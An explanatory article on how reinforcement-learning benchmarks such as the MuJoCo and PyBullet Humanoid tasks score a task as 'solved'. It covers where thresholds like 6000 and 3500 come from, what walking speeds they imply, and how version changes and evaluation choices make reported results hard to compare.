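# How reinforcement-learning control benchmarks define a "solved" task, and how reported results can be misread

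## How a simulated control task is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers compare learning methods on standard test tasks, many of which involve a simulated robot that must balance a pole, reach for a point with an arm, or run on two or four legs. Papers often report that a method has "solved" such a task, which usually means that its score passed a fixed number called the solving threshold. For a humanoid robot learning to walk, the usual thresholds are 6000 in the simulator MuJoCo and 3500 in the simulator PyBullet. Calculating the score takes several rounds of adding and averaging, and each round involves a choice that can change the result.

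### The humanoid task

Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, which documents the current MuJoCo version of the task, gives the goal as to "walk forward as fast as possible without falling over". The robot has a torso, two arms and two legs, with 17 motorised joints at the abdomen, hips, knees, shoulders and elbows. At every step of the simulation the controller receives 348 numbers that describe the body, such as joint angles, speeds and contact forces, and returns 17 torques (turning forces), one per joint. The simulator computes how the body moves over the next 0.015 seconds, and the task's code then issues a reward:

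reward = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques) − contact cost

The 5 is the alive bonus (also called the "survival bonus" or "healthy reward"), a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. Forward speed is in metres per second, and the contact cost is a small penalty for hard impacts. A humanoid that moves forward at 1 metre per second with every torque at 0.2 (half its limit) receives 5 + 1.25 − 0.07 = 6.18 on that step, before any contact cost.

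An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins with the robot upright, in a pose that the software varies slightly at random. If the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres, the software counts the robot as fallen and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode runs to the episode cap of 1000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an ending caused by the robot's state, such as a fall, "termination", and calls running out of time "truncation". Learning methods have to treat the two differently because a fallen robot can earn no more reward, while a robot still walking at step 1000 would have earned more if the episode had continued. A robot that falls at step 400 loses whatever reward the other 600 steps would have brought.

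### Simulators and collections of tasks

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Roboti LLC developed it, and for years most users needed a paid licence. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company acquired MuJoCo, made it free in October 2021, and published the source code in May 2022. Bullet is an open-source physics engine, and the PyBullet package lets programmers use it from Python. The Bullet Physics developers recommend PyBullet for robotics and reinforcement learning.

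A layer of software on top of either engine sets the reward formula, the rule for falling and the episode cap, and most researchers take that layer from a shared collection. OpenAI released the best known collection, OpenAI Gym, in 2016. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that subtle differences in the reward function or the set of actions could drastically alter a task's difficulty, which made it hard to compare results from different papers. Gym gave everyone the same definitions and attached a version number to each task, which OpenAI promised to raise whenever the task changed. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which contains eleven MuJoCo tasks, including a Humanoid task that has reached version 5.

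Version numbers have not always kept Humanoid results comparable. The Farama Foundation warns that the robot model in versions 2 and 3 changed slightly with Gym release 0.21.0, so training results from before and after that release are not comparable, even though the version numbers stayed the same. Version 4 had a bug that set the contact cost to zero. Until version 5, the code also gave the alive bonus on steps when the robot had already fallen. Readers therefore need to know the version, and sometimes the software release, to interpret a Humanoid score.

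Because MuJoCo still needed a paid licence, OpenAI also published Roboschool in 2017, a set of free tasks that run on Bullet. OpenAI retuned several of the robots to move more realistically, and for the humanoid it replaced the penalty on large torques with a penalty on energy use, calculated as torque multiplied by the joint's speed. In September 2019 OpenAI retired Roboschool and directed its users to PyBullet, which has its own tasks. PyBullet's humanoid keeps Roboschool's energy penalty, and according to a tutorial on the programming site CodeProject, its rewards are not directly comparable with MuJoCo's. Its controller also receives 44 numbers at each step, against 348 in the current MuJoCo version. The thresholds of 6000 and 3500 therefore apply to different tasks, although the tasks share a name and a purpose.

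### Five steps from reward to verdict

A learning method produces a policy, the trained controller that maps the robot's sensor readings to motor commands. Many policies are neural networks, but not all are. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained humanoids to walk with policies that do little more than multiply the sensor readings by a grid of learned numbers.

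Chance affects training at many points. A run is one training of a method from scratch, and each run has a random seed, an integer from which the software generates its "random" numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) attribute the differences between runs to randomness in the task, the exploratory actions a method tries, and the random numbers a policy starts with. They add that two runs with the same seed can still give different results, because machine-learning software on graphics processors does not always repeat a calculation exactly.

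Five steps lead from the reward formula to the word "solved".

1. The software adds up the rewards of one episode. The sum is the return. The task's designers made the main choices here when they wrote the reward formula and set the episode cap, but users can override the cap when they load a task, as Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* page explains.

2. The researcher lets the policy from one run attempt the task several times, without further training, and averages the returns. These attempts are the evaluation episodes, and their average return is the run score. The researcher chooses how many there are; Mania and Agarwal, with their colleagues, both used 100. The researcher also chooses which copy of the policy to test. Agarwal and colleagues tested policies after training had ended. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026),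 the score comes from whichever saved copy did best during training, a rule that favours methods whose policies peak and then decline. Agarwal and colleagues found that results from rules of this kind, which pick out a maximum, are generally not comparable with end-of-training scores.

3. The researcher combines the run scores into one figure, by a mean or a median. The number of runs is a choice too, and Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 were typical. A paper that covers many tasks may also report a median across tasks, which is a different quantity from the median across runs of a single task.

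4. The researcher compares the figure with a solving threshold. Some tasks have a registered threshold, stored in the benchmark's own code next to the episode cap. The Farama Foundation defines it as the reward "considered for an agent to have learnt the environment". The field is optional, and where it is empty, authors supply a number themselves. For Walker2d, a flat two-legged robot, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) sets the bar at 1500. Mania and colleagues used 4390 on an earlier version of the same task.

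5. The researcher writes that the method solved the task, or that it did not. What remains to decide is how much the word covers. It may describe the method, which could fail with other seeds, or only the best policy that came out of it. The two new methods in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* often failed to keep up their performance until the end of training, yet the researchers judged that the best saved copies "solve or perform competitively on the tasks".

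An invented walking task has an episode cap of 10 steps, an alive bonus of 2 per step and a threshold of 25. The policy from the first run also earns 1.2 per step for moving forward and loses 0.2 for effort, for a total of 3 per step. In four of its five evaluation episodes it walks until the cap, for a return of 30. In the last it falls after 4 steps, for a return of 12. Its run score is (30 + 30 + 30 + 30 + 12) / 5 = 26.4. The researcher then trains twice more with new seeds. The second run's policy never learns to walk and stands still, earning only the alive bonus. The third run's policy walks slowly and never falls.

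| Run | Returns of the five evaluation episodes | Run score | Reaches 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 12 | 26.4 | yes |
| 2 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | no |
| 3 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27 | yes |

The pass rate, the share of runs whose score reaches the threshold, is two out of three. The median of the three run scores, 26.4, is high enough to call the task solved, but the mean, 24.5, is not. If the researcher had stopped after four evaluation episodes, they would have missed the fall, the first run would have scored 30, and the mean would have risen to 25.7, which also passes.

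Mania and colleagues scored their policies for the MuJoCo Humanoid with Gym's default reward formula and averaged the returns of 100 episodes. They first trained with three seeds, as many papers did at the time. They set the threshold at 6000, which Salimans and colleagues had also used. Their method needed an average of 142,600 training episodes to reach it, and they described the task as "successfully solved".

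### Why researchers want a "solved" label

A return has no natural scale. The thresholds in *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) range from −3.75 for Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, to 9100 for a cart that balances a double pendulum. Every reward on Reacher is zero or negative, so the best possible return is about 0. Ant, a four-legged runner with a threshold of 5000 in the same paper, has no simple maximum because its reward rises with speed. The MuJoCo Humanoid has no simple maximum either. A reader cannot tell from returns of −25.5 on Pusher and 3163 on Walker2d which policy did well, but comparing each return with its task's threshold gives a yes-or-no answer.

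Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by giving their tasks a common scale, which Gym's tasks lack. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) keeps the reward on every step of its benchmark tasks between 0 and 1 and fixes episodes at 1000 steps, so every return falls between 0 and 1000. The reward for its simulated cheetah, for example, rises with running speed up to 10 metres per second and then stays constant. A return of 900 therefore means roughly the same thing on each task: the robot spent most of the episode at or near the goal.

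Another remedy is to rescale scores between two reference points. In Atari games, researchers commonly set random play at 0 and an average human player at 1, as Agarwal and colleagues describe. Robot control has no obvious counterpart to the human player. Tassa and colleagues point out that people cannot solve these tasks by hand, so they had to use learning programs to check that their tasks were solvable.

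The other reason for a fixed threshold is to measure how fast a method learns. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) were interested in both a method's final performance and the amount of experience it needs. They warned that researchers can raise final performance with arbitrary amounts of computation, so comparing it may mean comparing computing power rather than methods. They suggested measuring learning speed simply, by counting the episodes before average performance exceeds a threshold. They acknowledged that people choose this threshold "in an ad-hoc way", for example as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves.

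This measure, the time to threshold, is still in use, though its details vary. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* measures the time to the first training episode whose own return reaches the threshold, so a single lucky episode is enough, whereas Brockman and colleagues had asked for an average. A threshold also defines which runs fail, so researchers can compare success rates and account for failed runs. Mostakim, Batley and Saha (2026), in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications*, report success rates 1.3 to 9 times higher for their network design than for standard networks, and they include the resources used by failed runs when they compare how much training each design needs.

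Brax, a physics simulator from Google, has its own humanoid task. In a public discussion titled *Inconsistency in solved return for Humanoid environment*, the user LabChameleon asked whether there was an agreed score at which the task counted as solved, for use in a paper. The Brax paper suggested about 12,000 and the project's tutorial 13,000, while the user's own policies ran well at 12,100 to 12,400. A maintainer replied that the team had no particular number, and LabChameleon decided to write that the policies solved the task "qualitatively".

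## Where the thresholds come from

Solving thresholds began as a way to measure how fast a method learns. Brockman and colleagues gave the example of 90% of the performance a very heavily trained agent reaches, so the threshold depends on which agent is used. Suppose the best agent of 2016 levels off at a return of 4000 on some task. The threshold is then 3600, and a method that gets there in 1000 episodes learns twice as fast as one that needs 2000. If a better method later levels off at 8000, the old threshold is less than half of what that method reaches. It can still be used to compare learning speed, but it no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones. Brockman and colleagues did not write that passing the threshold means a method has solved the task.

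They also doubted that a score alone was enough to judge a method. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, contest organisers can hide the test answers. A control task has no hidden test set, so a researcher can tune a method on the same task used to score it. Gym's website therefore asked users to attach a write-up with their settings and a link to their code, and Brockman and colleagues hoped that other researchers would review the results as they would a paper.

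### A number in the code

A programmer who adds a task to Gym, which calls tasks "environments", fills in a short record for it. The documentation of mate-gym, a package built on Gym, reproduces the code that defines this record. One field, `reward_threshold`, holds the registered threshold, or `None` if the programmer leaves it out. Gym's programmers described it as the threshold both "for completing the environment" and for having learnt it, but they did not explain how to tell when a score has reached it.

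When a user loads a task, Gym's loading function reads the episode cap and adds a timer that stops each episode there, but it never uses the threshold stored beside the cap. Gym leaves users to compare their results with the threshold, and the threshold field does not specify how many episodes to average, how many runs to train, or whether to take a mean or a median. If a user loads a task with a longer cap, the threshold stays the same, even though a robot that stays on its feet can collect more reward in the extra time.

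OpenAI added thresholds to the MuJoCo tasks in version 1. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, version 1 followed soon after the original 2016 release and corrected several configuration errors. It also raised the episode cap for the robot tasks to 1000 steps, so the thresholds for running robots are meant for episodes of up to that length.

The table lists the registered thresholds for Gymnasium's eleven MuJoCo tasks.

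| Task | What the robot does | Episode cap | Registered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | runs on four legs | 1000 | 6000 |
| HalfCheetah | runs on two legs, in a flat world | 1000 | 4800 |
| Hopper | hops on one leg | 1000 | 3800 |
| Swimmer | swims with a three-part body | 1000 | 360 |
| InvertedPendulum | balances a pole on a cart | 1000 | 950 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | balances two jointed poles on a cart | 1000 | 9100 |
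| Reacher | touches a target with an arm | 50 | −3.75 |
| Pusher | pushes an object to a target | 100 | 0 |
| Walker2d | walks on two legs, in a flat world | 1000 | none |
| Humanoid | walks on two legs, in three dimensions | 1000 | none |
| HumanoidStandup | gets up from the ground | 1000 | none |

Most of these figures come from EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for a package that reimplements Gymnasium's tasks. EnvPool's list contains at least one error. It gives 6000 for Hopper, whereas Farama Foundation's *Hopper* gives 3800. The table uses 3800 because the Farama Foundation maintains the original task. The reward formula also makes 6000 look implausible. The hopper earns 1 per step for staying up plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for effort. Over a full episode, a score of 3800 requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second, while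 6000 would require about 5. EnvPool also lists 6000 for Ant, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong entry.

The Farama Foundation's official pages confirm two more rows of the table. *Ant* gives a threshold of 6000, and *Walker2D* lists a cap but no threshold. The table's values for HalfCheetah, Swimmer, the two pendulums, Reacher and Pusher come from EnvPool. The 2026 paper on quantum optical reinforcement learning uses the same values as the table for Reacher and the double pendulum, but sets Ant's threshold at 5000, below the registered 6000.

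Brockman and colleagues' 90% example does not explain all of these thresholds. In InvertedPendulum, the robot earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, to a maximum return of 1000. The threshold is 950, which is 90% of about 1056, a score no agent can reach. In Pusher, the threshold is 0, but the reward consists only of penalties for distance and effort, and the object starts away from its target. Every return is therefore below 0, so no policy can reach the threshold.

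The thresholds have not changed along with the tasks. Ant's threshold was 6000 in version 1 and is still 6000 in version 5. In between, the maintainers twice changed the software that connects the tasks to MuJoCo, and they corrected the code that awards the alive bonus. The robot models date from around 2012, and the Farama Foundation calls them unrealistic.

### The rule of 100 consecutive episodes

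Gym's early users had a rule for applying a threshold. OpenAI first published users' scores on Gym's website and later moved them to its *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone can edit. For each task with a threshold, the page defines "solving" as reaching a given average reward "over 100 consecutive trials". CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole for a reward of 1 per step, requires an average of 195. LunarLander requires 200, BipedalWalker 300, CarRacing 900 and Ant 6000.

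Unlike the code, the rule specifies that the score is the mean over 100 episodes. The episodes must be consecutive, so a user cannot pick the 100 best out of thousands, but can still report the best unbroken stretch. The rule does not specify how many runs to train, so a user who trains twenty times and succeeds once can post the success, and the page has no place to report the nineteen failures.

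Much of the page ranks users by how many episodes they took to solve a task. For LunarLander, the entries range from 16 to 499,474. For BipedalWalker, the user ZhiqingXiao reported 0 because the policy was a preset formula that needed no training. Under the 100-episode rule, a task therefore counts as solved once someone has a good enough policy, however they obtained it.

The page lists tasks without a threshold as "unsolved", which means only that nobody specified a number. Walker2d has this label even though users posted average scores as high as 7920. That entry and the next best, which scored 7670, both used a limit of 2000 steps per episode, twice the registered limit.

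An entry for CarRacing shows why Brockman and colleagues asked for code. The user had changed the reward during training, adding back some score when the car failed. This is a common way to help a method learn, but the user left the change in place for the final test. The posted average was 901, just over the threshold of 900. The page's editors tested the trained policy without the change and got 820. They reported the mistake and noted that they had found a similar one in another project.

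Some registered thresholds were wrong from the start. In FrozenLake, a character crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the average return is the share of attempts that succeed. The registered thresholds were 0.78 for the small 16-square grid and 0.99 for the large 64-square grid. ZhiqingXiao (2021), in *FrozenLake*, a correction to Gym's code, calculated the best average return that any policy could achieve. This needs no trial and error because Gym's code contains the exact probability that the character slips in each direction. The calculation works backwards from the last step before the episode cap, picking the move with the highest expected reward for every square at every step. The result for the first step is the best possible average, about 0.74 on the small grid and 0.91 on the large one. No policy could reach either threshold,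 and Gym's maintainers accepted the correction.

A user could still have passed the old test by luck. A perfect player who succeeds 74% of the time will reach at least 78 successes in about one in five batches of 100 attempts. A learner gets many such chances if its latest 100 episodes are checked repeatedly during training. On the large grid, a perfect player would reach 99 successes in only about one in a thousand batches.

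### The Humanoid's 6000

Humanoid has no registered threshold, so researchers who wanted one chose their own, and their choices differed widely. *Q-Prop* (2016) used 2500, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) used 5280, and *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used 6000.

A run that scores 5500 would meet the thresholds used by Gu and Rajeswaran but not the one used by Salimans. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons of learning speed. If one paper counts episodes to reach 2500 and another counts episodes to reach 6000, the first method can look much faster even if both learn at the same rate.

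Mania and colleagues adopted a threshold of 6000 in 2018, arguing that reaching the lower thresholds does not show locomotion. Their argument rests mostly on the alive bonus, since a humanoid that only stands until the episode's time limit collects 5000 from the bonus alone. This supports a threshold well above 5000, but it does not favor 6000 over 5800 or 6500.

*ClipUp* (Toklu et al., 2020) calls a score of 6000 the "official threshold" for the MuJoCo Humanoid task, but no official source supports that description.

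Several sources indicate that Humanoid has no reward threshold, though some are stronger evidence than others. The Farama Foundation's Humanoid page gives no threshold, but this is weak evidence because the summary at the top of the page also omits the episode cap, which does exist. The page notes that version 1 "added reward_threshold to environments", but the same note appears on the page for Walker2d, which has no threshold. EnvPool's entry is stronger evidence, since it gives Humanoid's episode cap and omits only the threshold. OpenAI's wiki is the most explicit. It states that Humanoid has no specified threshold and describes solving the task as "acquiring human like motions", without giving a number or a way to measure this. Anyone can edit the wiki, and EnvPool has the Hopper error, so neither is fully reliable, but they are consistent with each other and with the official page.

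Humanoid's threshold of 6000 may have been called "official" through confusion with Ant, which does have a registered threshold of 6000 in the same collection. This is only a guess, since none of the documents records such a mix-up. The Humanoid figure is a convention among researchers. Salimans and colleagues used it, Mania and colleagues gave a reason for keeping it, and later authors could cite both.

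A registered threshold is tied to a particular task version and stored with that version's cap on episode length. A conventional threshold such as 6000 has no such record, so a paper that cites one has to state the task version, the cap and the number of evaluation episodes itself. The maintainers also use the word "solve" loosely. When the Farama Foundation announced version 5 of the MuJoCo environments, it described TD3 and SAC, two widely used learning methods, as able to "solve even the most complex of the MuJoCo problems", but it gave no score for any of them.

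### The PyBullet Humanoid's 3500

Toklu and colleagues credited the 3500 threshold for the PyBullet Humanoid to Roboschool, OpenAI's earlier set of Bullet tasks, citing Oleg Klimov and John Schulman (2017).

Roboschool plausibly needed its own thresholds. OpenAI explained in its announcement that it had retuned Walker2d to move more slowly and made Ant heavier so that the robot would usually keep two or more legs on the ground. A slower robot earns less for speed, and the humanoid's new effort penalty changes the return for the same walk, so MuJoCo's thresholds could not be reused unchanged. But the announcement does not mention 3500 or a threshold for any other task.

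Roboschool's README lists all twelve tasks and gives no thresholds either. It does record that in July 2017 OpenAI moved every task to version 1 because it had increased the penalty for stuck joints, which improved the odds of getting a good policy. The larger penalty would make a threshold chosen for the May release somewhat harder to reach after July. A citation to "Roboschool (2017)" does not show which version the 3500 refers to.

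If OpenAI did set the number, it is most likely in Roboschool's registration code. The attribution is plausible, though unconfirmed, because both people whom Toklu and colleagues credited had worked on tasks with thresholds. OpenAI's wiki names Klimov as the creator of LunarLander, BipedalWalker and CarRacing, which all have one. Schulman co-wrote the Gym paper, and ZhiqingXiao traced the unreachable FrozenLake thresholds to a change Schulman had made to the code. Roboschool's tasks use Gym's registry, and the README includes a one-line command that prints their names from it. Anyone with a working copy of Roboschool can check by changing that command slightly to print each task's threshold as well.

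Even if Roboschool registered a threshold of 3500, that would not be the official threshold for PyBullet's Humanoid, because PyBullet has its own registration code. So does pybullet-gym, a separate community package. The documents describing Roboschool do not show whether either package registers a threshold for its humanoid. Toklu and colleagues cited Roboschool even though they trained on the PyBullet task, which suggests that they knew of no PyBullet figure. Papers that use 3500 should therefore identify it as borrowed from Roboschool.

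## What a score of 6000 or 3500 requires of the robot

The reward formulas set how many points a robot earns for each second of standing and each metre of walking, so readers can use them to work out how a robot that scores 6000 or 3500 moves. Neither score came with a description of that movement.

### The MuJoCo Humanoid: 12 metres in 15 seconds

Besides its alive bonus of 5 per step, the MuJoCo Humanoid earns 1.25 times its forward speed. The Farama Foundation defines forward speed as the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in one fixed direction during the step, divided by the 0.015 seconds the step lasts. Over a whole episode the speeds add up to a distance, and each metre gained is worth 1.25 / 0.015 = 83.3 points, however quickly the robot covers it:

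return = 5 × steps survived + 83.3 × metres gained − penalties

Standing still for a full episode earns about 5000 points, so to score 6000 the robot has to move forward 12 metres. Over the 15 seconds of an episode, that is an average of 0.8 metres per second, well below the 1.4 or so at which most adults walk. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reported solving 3D humanoid walking in 10 minutes. That was the time taken to reach a score of 6000, so the claim refers to walking at about this pace.

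The penalties raise the required speed a little. Each of the 17 motors has a torque limit of 0.4, so a controller that stays within the limits loses at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.27 points per step to the torque penalty. A robot that ran every motor at its limit for the whole episode would lose 272 points and would need to cover 15.3 metres, or about 1 metre per second. The contact penalty is 0.0000005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, capped at 10 points per step. A steady force of 400 newtons on one foot takes away 0.08 points per step, or 80 over an episode, about as much as one metre of walking earns. Because the formula squares the forces, a robot that stamps loses far more points than one that treads softly.

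Older descriptions of the task can make 6000 look much harder than this. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper on training many simulated robots at once, gives MuJoCo's weight on running speed as 0.25. If that meant 0.25 points per metre per second, a robot would have to run at 4 metres per second to score 6000. The difference probably comes from how the code measures speed. MuJoCo computes each step in five ticks of 0.003 seconds. If the code divides the distance covered in a whole step by the length of one tick, the speed comes out five times too high, and a weight of 0.25 on that speed is equivalent to a weight of 1.25 on the true speed. Both calculations give 83.3 points per metre.

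### Lower thresholds, falls and fast runners

Mania and colleagues' objection to the lower thresholds is stronger for 2500 than for 5280. A robot can score 2500 without walking, by standing for 500 steps (7.5 seconds) and then collapsing. It can even score 2500 by running the wrong way at 2 metres per second for the full episode, because the 2500-point penalty for covering those 30 metres cancels only half of its alive bonus.

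A score of 5280 is slightly more than a robot can get by only standing, but it is poor evidence of walking. Mania and colleagues pointed out that a humanoid can raise its return above 5000 by falling forward at the end of an episode. The torso starts 1.4 metres above the ground, and the episode ends when it drops below 1 metre. A robot that tips over its feet like a plank moves its torso forward by about 1 metre before then, which earns roughly 80 points. To reach 5280, it has to move forward 3.4 metres, which it can do by shuffling at 0.22 metres per second.

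A robot could also reach 6000 while falling in every evaluation episode, because a faster robot earns more per step and needs fewer steps. Before penalties, a robot moving at 3 metres per second earns 8.75 per step and passes 6000 after 686 steps, or 10.3 seconds, and one moving at 5 metres per second passes it after 534 steps, or about 8 seconds.

The best policies score far above 6000. Mania and colleagues trained some that averaged more than 11,500, which means running 78 metres in 15 seconds, or 5.2 metres per second. A policy that barely exceeds 6000 without falling covers less than a sixth of that distance, but both count as having "solved" the task if a paper reports only whether a policy passed.

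### The PyBullet Humanoid: at least 1.5 metres per second

PyBullet's humanoid descends from the one in Roboschool, and *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* lists Roboschool's weights next to MuJoCo's. The Roboschool humanoid earns an alive bonus of 2 per step and 1 point for each metre per second of speed. Four penalties then reduce its reward:

- an energy cost, with a weight of 4.25, on each motor's torque multiplied by its joint's speed
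- a small cost, with a weight of 0.1, on the average squared motor command
- 0.2 for every joint that has reached the end of its range
- a foot-contact cost with a weight of 1

*PyBullet Ant Environment*, a set of user notes on the four-legged robot in the pybullet-gym package, describes a reward with the same parts. The ant earns points for staying up and for progress toward a target 1 kilometre away, and loses points for electricity use, averaged over its motors, and for joints at their limits. The notes list the foot penalty as 0 and describe it as a work in progress, so it may not apply to PyBullet's humanoid either.

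A score of 3500 over 1000 steps averages 3.5 points per step. If PyBullet kept Roboschool's weights, 2 of those points come from the alive bonus and the other 1.5 must come from moving toward the target. Any penalties can only lower the score, so a robot that stays up for the full episode must average at least 1.5 metres per second to reach 3500.

In practice the robot has to go faster. If torque times joint speed averages 0.1 in the code's units and one joint is always at the end of its range, the robot loses 0.43 per step for energy and 0.2 for the joint, and it needs to run at about 2.1 metres per second to pass. The energy penalty also rises with the pace of the gait, because Roboschool's formula gives a motor a large penalty for swinging a leg quickly and almost no penalty for holding a joint still. MuJoCo's formula penalizes an equally hard push by the same amount whether or not the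 joint is moving.

*ClipUp* (Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava, 2020) cites the creator of PyBullet as saying that the PyBullet humanoid task is much harder than MuJoCo's, and adds that researchers rarely report success on it. The reward formula explains some of the difficulty, because a robot has to move almost twice as fast to meet the usual threshold as it does on the MuJoCo task. The robots and simulators also differ, but the formula doesn't show how much that matters.

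### Why the two scores are not comparable

The table shows how much of each score a robot can collect by staying upright for 1000 steps, and how fast it must move to earn the rest. The speeds do not account for any penalties.

| Task and score | Points for staying up | Share of the score | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 2500 | 5000 | 200% | none |
| MuJoCo, 5280 | 5000 | 95% | 0.22 m/s |
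| MuJoCo, 6000 | 5000 | 83% | 0.8 m/s |
| MuJoCo, 11,500 | 5000 | 43% | 5.2 m/s |
| PyBullet, 3500 | 2000 | 57% | 1.5 m/s |

The reward for not falling makes up five sixths of MuJoCo's 6000 and a little over half of PyBullet's 3500, so a robot must walk faster to reach 3500. Before penalties, a humanoid that walks at 0.8 metres per second and never falls scores 6000 under MuJoCo's formula and 2800 under Roboschool's, so it meets only the first threshold. At 1.5 metres per second, it scores 6875 and 3500. No single factor converts one scale into the other, because the formulas give different weights to surviving, moving and using energy.

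Some published comparisons mix different tasks. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* compares its own 16 minutes of training a humanoid to run with 10 minutes for Salimans and colleagues and 21 minutes for Mania and colleagues. The last two figures are times to reach 6000 on the MuJoCo task, while the 16 minutes are for a different humanoid with an alive bonus of 2 and heavier penalties. Because the tasks differ, the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much hardware each method needs.

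Two humanoid tasks may differ even if both run in MuJoCo. Mania and colleagues left the Humanoid out of their comparison with SAC, a popular learning method, because SAC's developers had tested it on the version in rllab, another collection of tasks. The developers had told Mania's group that Gym's version was harder for SAC because of how it describes the state of the body.

### Odd gaits that can pass

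The forward reward in the MuJoCo formula depends on where the centre of mass goes, regardless of which way the robot faces or which limbs carry it. The only rules about posture are limits on the height of the torso, and some learning methods find very strange ways to walk within them.

Salimans and colleagues trained humanoids by making random changes to a whole policy and shifting it toward the changes that raised the return. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards. The researchers never saw this with TRPO, an established method that randomly varies individual actions, and they took the difference as a sign that the two methods explore differently. Mania and colleagues, who also made random changes to whole policies, found humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

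A robot that faces backward can still reach 6000 if it travels in the rewarded direction. It gets the same 83.3 points per metre as any other robot, so it needs a speed of 0.8 metres per second. A robot that travels in the opposite direction scores below 5000, which is less than it would get by standing still. The backward walkers in these experiments were almost certainly travelling in the rewarded direction, because a method that searches for higher returns would not keep a gait that scores worse than standing still.

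A humanoid that walks sideways can pass on the same terms. It gets full credit for its speed if it sidesteps in the rewarded direction, but its score stays near 5000 if it drifts at a right angle to that direction. A humanoid walking at 1.4 metres per second can also pass while veering 55 degrees off course, because it still gains 0.8 metres in the rewarded direction each second.

A robot that hops on one leg passes the 6000 threshold if it keeps its torso above 1 metre and moves fast enough, though hard landings add to its contact cost. A robot that moves in loops passes if it is 12 metres forward by the end. If it circles on the spot, it finishes at about 5000, so it would pass a threshold of 2500 but fail 6000.

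Mania and colleagues found the strange gaits on random seeds where training went slowly. Such gaits may therefore reach 6000 late or never, even though the formula doesn't rule them out. Mania and colleagues also argued more broadly that the gaits were common and that researchers who train with only a few seeds may miss them.

The Roboschool reward has no term for facing forward either, so a backward walker can also pass 3500. Designers can discourage this by rewarding the robot's heading. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* gives its humanoid 0.5 per step for facing within about 37 degrees of its target and 0.05 for keeping its torso upright. A robot that walks backwards toward the target loses 0.625 per step instead of gaining 0.5. Over 1000 steps the difference is 1125 points, and the robot would have to move 1.1 metres per second faster to make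 up for it.

The same paper also uses thresholds at which the robots visibly start doing something new. On HumanoidFlagrunHarder, a task in which the humanoid must get up off the ground and chase a moving target, this happens at around 2500, when the robots learn to stand up from sitting and begin to walk. A threshold chosen this way describes what the robot can do, but only for that task and reward formula.

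A passing score also does not show how well the robot copes with surprises. The MuJoCo Humanoid starts every episode in almost the same pose, because the software changes each starting position and velocity by at most 0.01, and it walks on flat ground with no obstacles. When OpenAI released Roboschool, it reported that policies for the older walking tasks tended to repeat a single cycle of movement, and that a small push often made the robot fall. A hundred evaluation episodes that all begin alike would not reveal this. OpenAI added two harder tasks in which the humanoid has to steer toward a moving flag. In one of them, HumanoidFlagrunHarder, it also has to recover from cubes thrown at it. The policies for these tasks could recover from many situations, but they walked more slowly and less naturally than policies that only had to move forward.

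### The same walk on a different version

Software changes can alter a robot's score even if it walks exactly as before. The clearest case is the contact cost, which penalizes hard landings. In version 3 and earlier, users who installed a release of mujoco-py (the package that connects Python to MuJoCo) later than 2.0 reported that contact forces were always zero, so hard landings went unpenalized. The bug in version 4 removed the penalty for everyone, and version 5 restored it with the weights from version 3.

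If a humanoid scored exactly 6000 on version 4 and its feet strike the ground softly enough to lose only 0.08 per step, the same walk scores 5920 on version 5 and fails. If it lands hard, with squared forces that average a million, it loses 0.5 per step and scores 5500. To get back to 6000, it would have to cover 6 more metres, which means walking at 1.2 metres per second or more.

Version 5's correction to the alive bonus hardly affects scores with the default settings. The episode ends on the step when the torso leaves its permitted range, so the old code added only one extra 5-point bonus per fall. The correction had a larger effect on training, which the Farama Foundation's announcement reports is faster as a result. A comparison of time to threshold between versions 4 and 5 could therefore show an improvement caused by the change in the task rather than by the method.

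Changes to the robot itself are harder to convert into points. Before version 5, Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the same motor commands produce a different walk, and the new score can't be calculated from the reward formula. The change to the Humanoid's body in Gym release 0.21.0 raises the same problem.

Researchers usually cannot settle the matter by running an old policy on the new version. Version 5 dropped 28 of the Humanoid's 376 inputs because they were always zero, so a policy trained on version 4 cannot run on version 5 without changes. Another 78 inputs describe contact forces. A policy trained while the fault held these at zero would now receive nonzero values, which might change how it walks.

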